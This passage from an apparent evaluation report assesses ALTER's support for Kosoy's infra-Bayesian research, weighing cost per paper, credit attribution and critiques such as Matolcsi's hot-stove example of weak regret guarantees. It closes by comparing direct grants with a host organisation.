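| Bandits with credal sets | Kosoy | May 2024, in a journal July 2025 | Reviewed paper | Master's student, with money from MIRI and others |
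| Regret bounds for robust decisions | Appel and Kosoy | April 2025 | Reviewed paper | US sister project, by then CORAL (Appel), and ALTER (Kosoy) |
| Ambiguous online learning | Kosoy | June 2025 | Preprint | ALTER |

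## Judging whether the support was worth its cost

ALTER was one of several supporters of the agenda, so an evaluator first has to work out which results to credit to ALTER. Appel and Kosoy had founded infra-Bayesianism before ALTER launched, and MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund also paid Kosoy directly.

Kosoy also counts her doctoral research in Shay Moran's group at the Technion as the same work, so the university, the research group and the charity can each list the same paper among their achievements. Anyone who adds up their reports would then count it three times. Sorting the work by what ALTER did for it is safer.

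| ALTER's part | Work |
|---|---|
| Employed the researcher, with money from funders | Weinstein's work with Kosoy; Kosoy's work from 2024, including *Ambiguous Online Learning* and her share of the paper with Appel |
| Helped to manage people whom another organisation employed | Szucs's post on quantum mechanics; Appel's share of the paper with Kosoy |
| Reported results that others had supported | The haggling post; Cataltepe's work on string machines |
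| Had little or no part | The founding posts; physicalism; most of Kosoy's paper on bandits |

ALTER's claim is strongest in the top row, and ALTER doesn't overstate its claim in the other rows. In mid-2026 it called the team's work "substantively separate" from its own.

### What $400,000 bought

The year in which the group spent about $400,000, by Kosoy's account, probably ended at some point between early 2025 and March 2026.

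If the year ended in July 2025, three papers came out during it: Appel and Kosoy's in April, *Ambiguous Online Learning* in June and the journal version of Kosoy's bandit paper in July. That is about $133,000 a paper. If the year ended in May, only Appel and Kosoy's paper came out during it, and the cost triples to $400,000 a paper.

The dates on the papers also don't reliably show when the authors did the work. Kosoy had finished the thesis behind the bandit paper by May 2024, so most of the paper's cost probably fell in earlier years. Appel and Kosoy could have split their 83 pages into three papers, which would have made each look cheaper without adding any mathematics. A funder who judged theorists by cost per paper would encourage them to split papers and discourage them from spending two years on a definition.

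The cost per researcher was $200,000 for a team of two, or $160,000 if Szucs was also there for half the year. That is substantial but not extravagant, since Kosoy had offered salaries of $60,000 to $180,000 in 2022 and the total presumably had to cover administration and travel as well.

### What a funder could count instead

A funder could list the open problems at the start of a grant and later check which ones the team had solved. Appel and Kosoy, for instance, closed the gap in the regret bound from Kosoy's bandit paper, at least with respect to the number of coordinates. ALTER's prize announcement would also have served as such a list. Of its topics, Szucs's result advanced physicalism and the haggling post is close to the one on games, but learning with traps had no comparable result by mid-2025.

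This measure has its own weakness, because a team that sets its own problems can choose easy ones. A funder could reduce this risk by asking an outside mathematician to rank the problems before work starts.

Another useful measure would be how many people can continue the research. Of the three researchers hired for the agenda from 2022 on, only Appel, who had helped to found the agenda, was still in his job in mid-2025. One of Kosoy's scholars reported in early 2023 that, by her reckoning, only three people in the world fully understood the founding posts. Raising that number to six might be more valuable than another theorem, because the research could then continue if any one of them left.

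There is little evidence that others have used the work. The best example is UK AISI's list of problems, which mentions two of Kosoy's constructions. In 2023, nLab, a reference site for mathematicians, had a short entry on infra-Bayesianism, last revised that May, which only described the theory. A reader of the forum posts noticed that one kind of infra-Bayesian belief is almost the same as a structure that the computer scientists Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli had defined. This suggests that the definition is natural, but not that anyone outside the group uses the theory built on it.

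Funders' reasons for supporting the mathematics might help, but ALTER reported only the reasons that SFF's grantors gave in 2024, which were about the charity as a whole.

### Whether learners need a new theory

The argument for funding infra-Bayesianism starts from the concern that a Bayesian learner's prior may leave out the real environment. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, this can happen because no-free-lunch theorems imply that an agent cannot treat every environment as possible.

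Pathak accepts that a learner can't simulate anything more complex than itself, but asks when learning requires an exact simulation. Often an approximate pattern is enough. A gambling machine might choose its winning button by an enormous secret calculation but still pick the left one on 90% of days, and a simple learner could profit from that. Exact simulation matters much more when the world responds to the learner's own reasoning, as another learner might. The need for a new theory is therefore clearest in situations with several agents, where Kosoy's group has proved the least.

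*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes a classical result that also weakens the argument. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable sequence and favours those that short programs can produce. If every second bit of a sequence is the same and no program can compute the others, the sequence is outside the hypothesis class. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that the method still learns to predict the regular bits.

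However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the proof doesn't cover regular bits with some random noise. Matolcsi also thinks a good theory of learning should make such a simple ability obvious, instead of requiring a hard theorem to prove it. Infra-Bayesianism does make it obvious, because one of its hypotheses can describe the regular bits and leave the rest unspecified.

Another reader questioned the worst-case rule, pointing out that nobody plans their life on the assumption that they will have a stroke in the next few seconds. The reply was that one of the agent's hypotheses can limit the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is right. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This is a good answer if the agent has suitable hypotheses, but Matolcsi found that the agent may need very detailed ones.

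### The hot stove

Matolcsi was well placed to criticise the theory. He studied it for over three months as one of Kosoy's MATS scholars, and later received three quarters of the prize money in Wentworth's contest to explain it. He asks whether an agent with low regret will also behave sensibly in a world that its hypotheses don't fully describe.

Suppose an agent decides each day whether to touch a hot stove, and then sees whether it rains. Touching the stove gives it a loss of 1 and no benefit. Under each of its hypotheses, rain has a fixed probability and is independent from day to day. The agent touches the stove every day as long as the weather strictly alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day, and never touches it again once the pattern breaks.

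Under each of these hypotheses the pattern soon breaks, and the policy's average total loss stays below 2.2 however long the agent lives. By the standards of learning theory, the agent has learned the class, but it burns its hand every day if the weather really does alternate.

Credal sets solve only part of the problem, because a low-regret agent can still waste any good luck that its hypotheses don't explain. Suppose that the agent loses 3 on each rainy day and that one hypothesis leaves the weather completely open. Under that hypothesis, the worst case is rain every day, with a loss of 3 a day. If it actually rains every other day, the agent loses only 1.5 a day on average. It can then add a daily burn that loses it another 1, and its total of 2.5 a day is still better than the worst case.

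A more specific hypothesis can prevent this without describing the weather completely. In Matolcsi's example, adapted to the stove, it rains except on days whose number is divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, so about 61% of days are rainy. Suppose the hypothesis is only that days divisible by 4 or 9 are dry. Then it rains on at most two thirds of days, and the agent can limit its loss to 3 × 2/3 = 2 a day by leaving the stove alone. If it touched the stove every day, it would lose about 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 a day, so an agent with low regret under this hypothesis must stop.

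Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees improve on classical ones but are still "pretty weak". The agent needs hypotheses that explain most of its good luck, and he sees no clear way to tell how detailed they need to be.

He considered adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything except the stove, but found it hard to choose a period for the average. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad weather can refute all such hypotheses. If it is the agent's whole life, a similar hypothesis could be that the stove burns for the first half of that life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by burning its hand for half its life.

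The replies under the post appear to be Kosoy's. She first defended the behaviour as exploration, pointing out that early experiments with chemicals might have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned that the stove burns. She then argued, more convincingly, that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but a natural algorithm would touch it only if doing so made sense under some plausible hypothesis.

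Kosoy also tried to define a stricter standard that would rule the behaviour out, but withdrew it because two hypotheses, one more specific than the other, can both be true even when no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never exclude every hidden benefit.

### Whether the later theorems answer the critics

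IUCB, the algorithm in Kosoy's bandit paper, is close to the kind she had in mind. It pulls an arm only if that arm is best under a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. But it can still keep a false hypothesis by luck. Suppose it sees only its total loss, and its current hypothesis is the false one that it loses 2.5 a day if it touches the stove and 3 if it doesn't. In alternating weather, it really does lose 2.5 a day by touching the stove, so it could keep touching it and never discover that it would lose only 1.5 by leaving the stove alone.

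The newer regret bounds don't remove this problem. Matolcsi knew that Kosoy had an unpublished paper on such bounds, and he thought exact rates made no difference to his examples. A larger set of hypotheses would help, but the bounds get worse as the set grows. The new papers don't identify a set that is both rich enough for the real world and small enough to learn quickly.

The new papers address another complaint from early 2023, that the theory had many definitions and few results. Traps, which the critics also listed as unsolved, remain a problem.

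Kosoy can also point to a success that doesn't depend on the new papers. In *Newcomb's problem*, someone who predicts the agent's choices puts a large prize in a box only if they expect the agent to turn down a small one. In some repeated games of this kind, an ordinary learning agent never reaches the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian agent provably does. The proof doesn't cover games in which the predictor's actions depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. One reader suspected that the original method had the right answer built in, because it relied on assigning an infinite reward to impossible cases. Kosoy replied that a newer version doesn't need to do this.

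A more serious objection for alignment is that physicalism's monotonicity principle makes a life of torture no worse than no life at all. Kosoy's best defence in 2023 was that the universe probably has limited room, so torture would take up space that the agent could use for something good.

This defence fails when torture is useful. Suppose there is room for ten happy lives, each worth 1, and torturing one person would create room for two more. The agent would prefer eleven happy lives and one tortured life to ten happy lives. The non-monotonic version of physicalism is a more promising response.

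### Ideal agents and real ones

Even a complete theory would be of little use if real AI systems were nothing like the agents it describes. The first dangerous systems might run on a jumble of learned rules that does not closely approximate any ideal agent. A theory of ideal agents might then be no more help in predicting their behaviour than the perfect strategy for chess is in predicting a particular player's mistakes. Matolcsi doubted that this kind of theorising could even establish which hypotheses are realistic for an agent smaller than its world.

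Kosoy thinks that a rich set of hypotheses with manageable computations very probably exists. Deep learning uses simple algorithms and works in many fields, and she expects this to have a mathematical reason. She also suggests that an agent could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people often seem to do, and so consider far more of them.

This is a good reason to look for a mathematical theory of learning, but a weaker reason to expect infra-Bayesianism to be part of it. Kosoy does not usually regard making language-model agents safer as a viable route to alignment, and wants to complete the theory of agents before judging which approaches are most promising. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon, built by roughly current methods, should probably put a low value on her agenda, while one who expects more time, or a change to better-understood methods, has a much stronger reason to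 pay for it.

### Would direct grants have worked as well?

Kosoy's bandit paper shows that direct grants can support this research. Her grants also protected her from the troubles at ALTER that put Weinstein's post at risk after FTX collapsed.

Appel might have done just as well with a grant of his own. He joined the US project about two years after Kosoy first advertised for a mathematician. At the salaries in her advertisement, the roughly $107,000 that ALTER kept from the FTX grant would have paid him for 7 to 21 months. But it is unclear whether he was available in 2022, and Kosoy wanted new people, so this comparison is much easier to make in hindsight.

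A host was more useful to people who were less established. Szucs had recently finished his placement at MATS and might have struggled to raise his own salary, but the US project could offer him an ordinary job. A host can also deal with the consequences when a funder fails. ALTER negotiated a settlement with the FTX debtors, which a mathematician with a personal grant might have had to do alone.

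ARIA's reports and meetings would have been a burden for a lone researcher. But Ashgro already held the contract, so it might have been able to pay Kosoy as a contractor without involving ALTER. ALTER added a job in Israel and a little of Manheim's time, though it planned for both him and Kosoy to attend ARIA's review meeting in February 2025.

The larger cost was probably Kosoy's time. If she spent one day a week managing the team, that time would be worth $40,000 a year at $200,000 a year per researcher, about as much as Ashgro's highest usual fee on the whole budget. It would also have taken a fifth of her time away from mathematics that hardly anyone else could do.

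Direct grants would probably have been enough to produce the bandit paper, and quite possibly the paper with Appel. Szucs's work on quantum mechanics is the result most likely to have depended on a host organization. For a funder who wanted to support only the two founders, direct grants would have been simpler and probably faster, at least until ARIA offered money under a contract.
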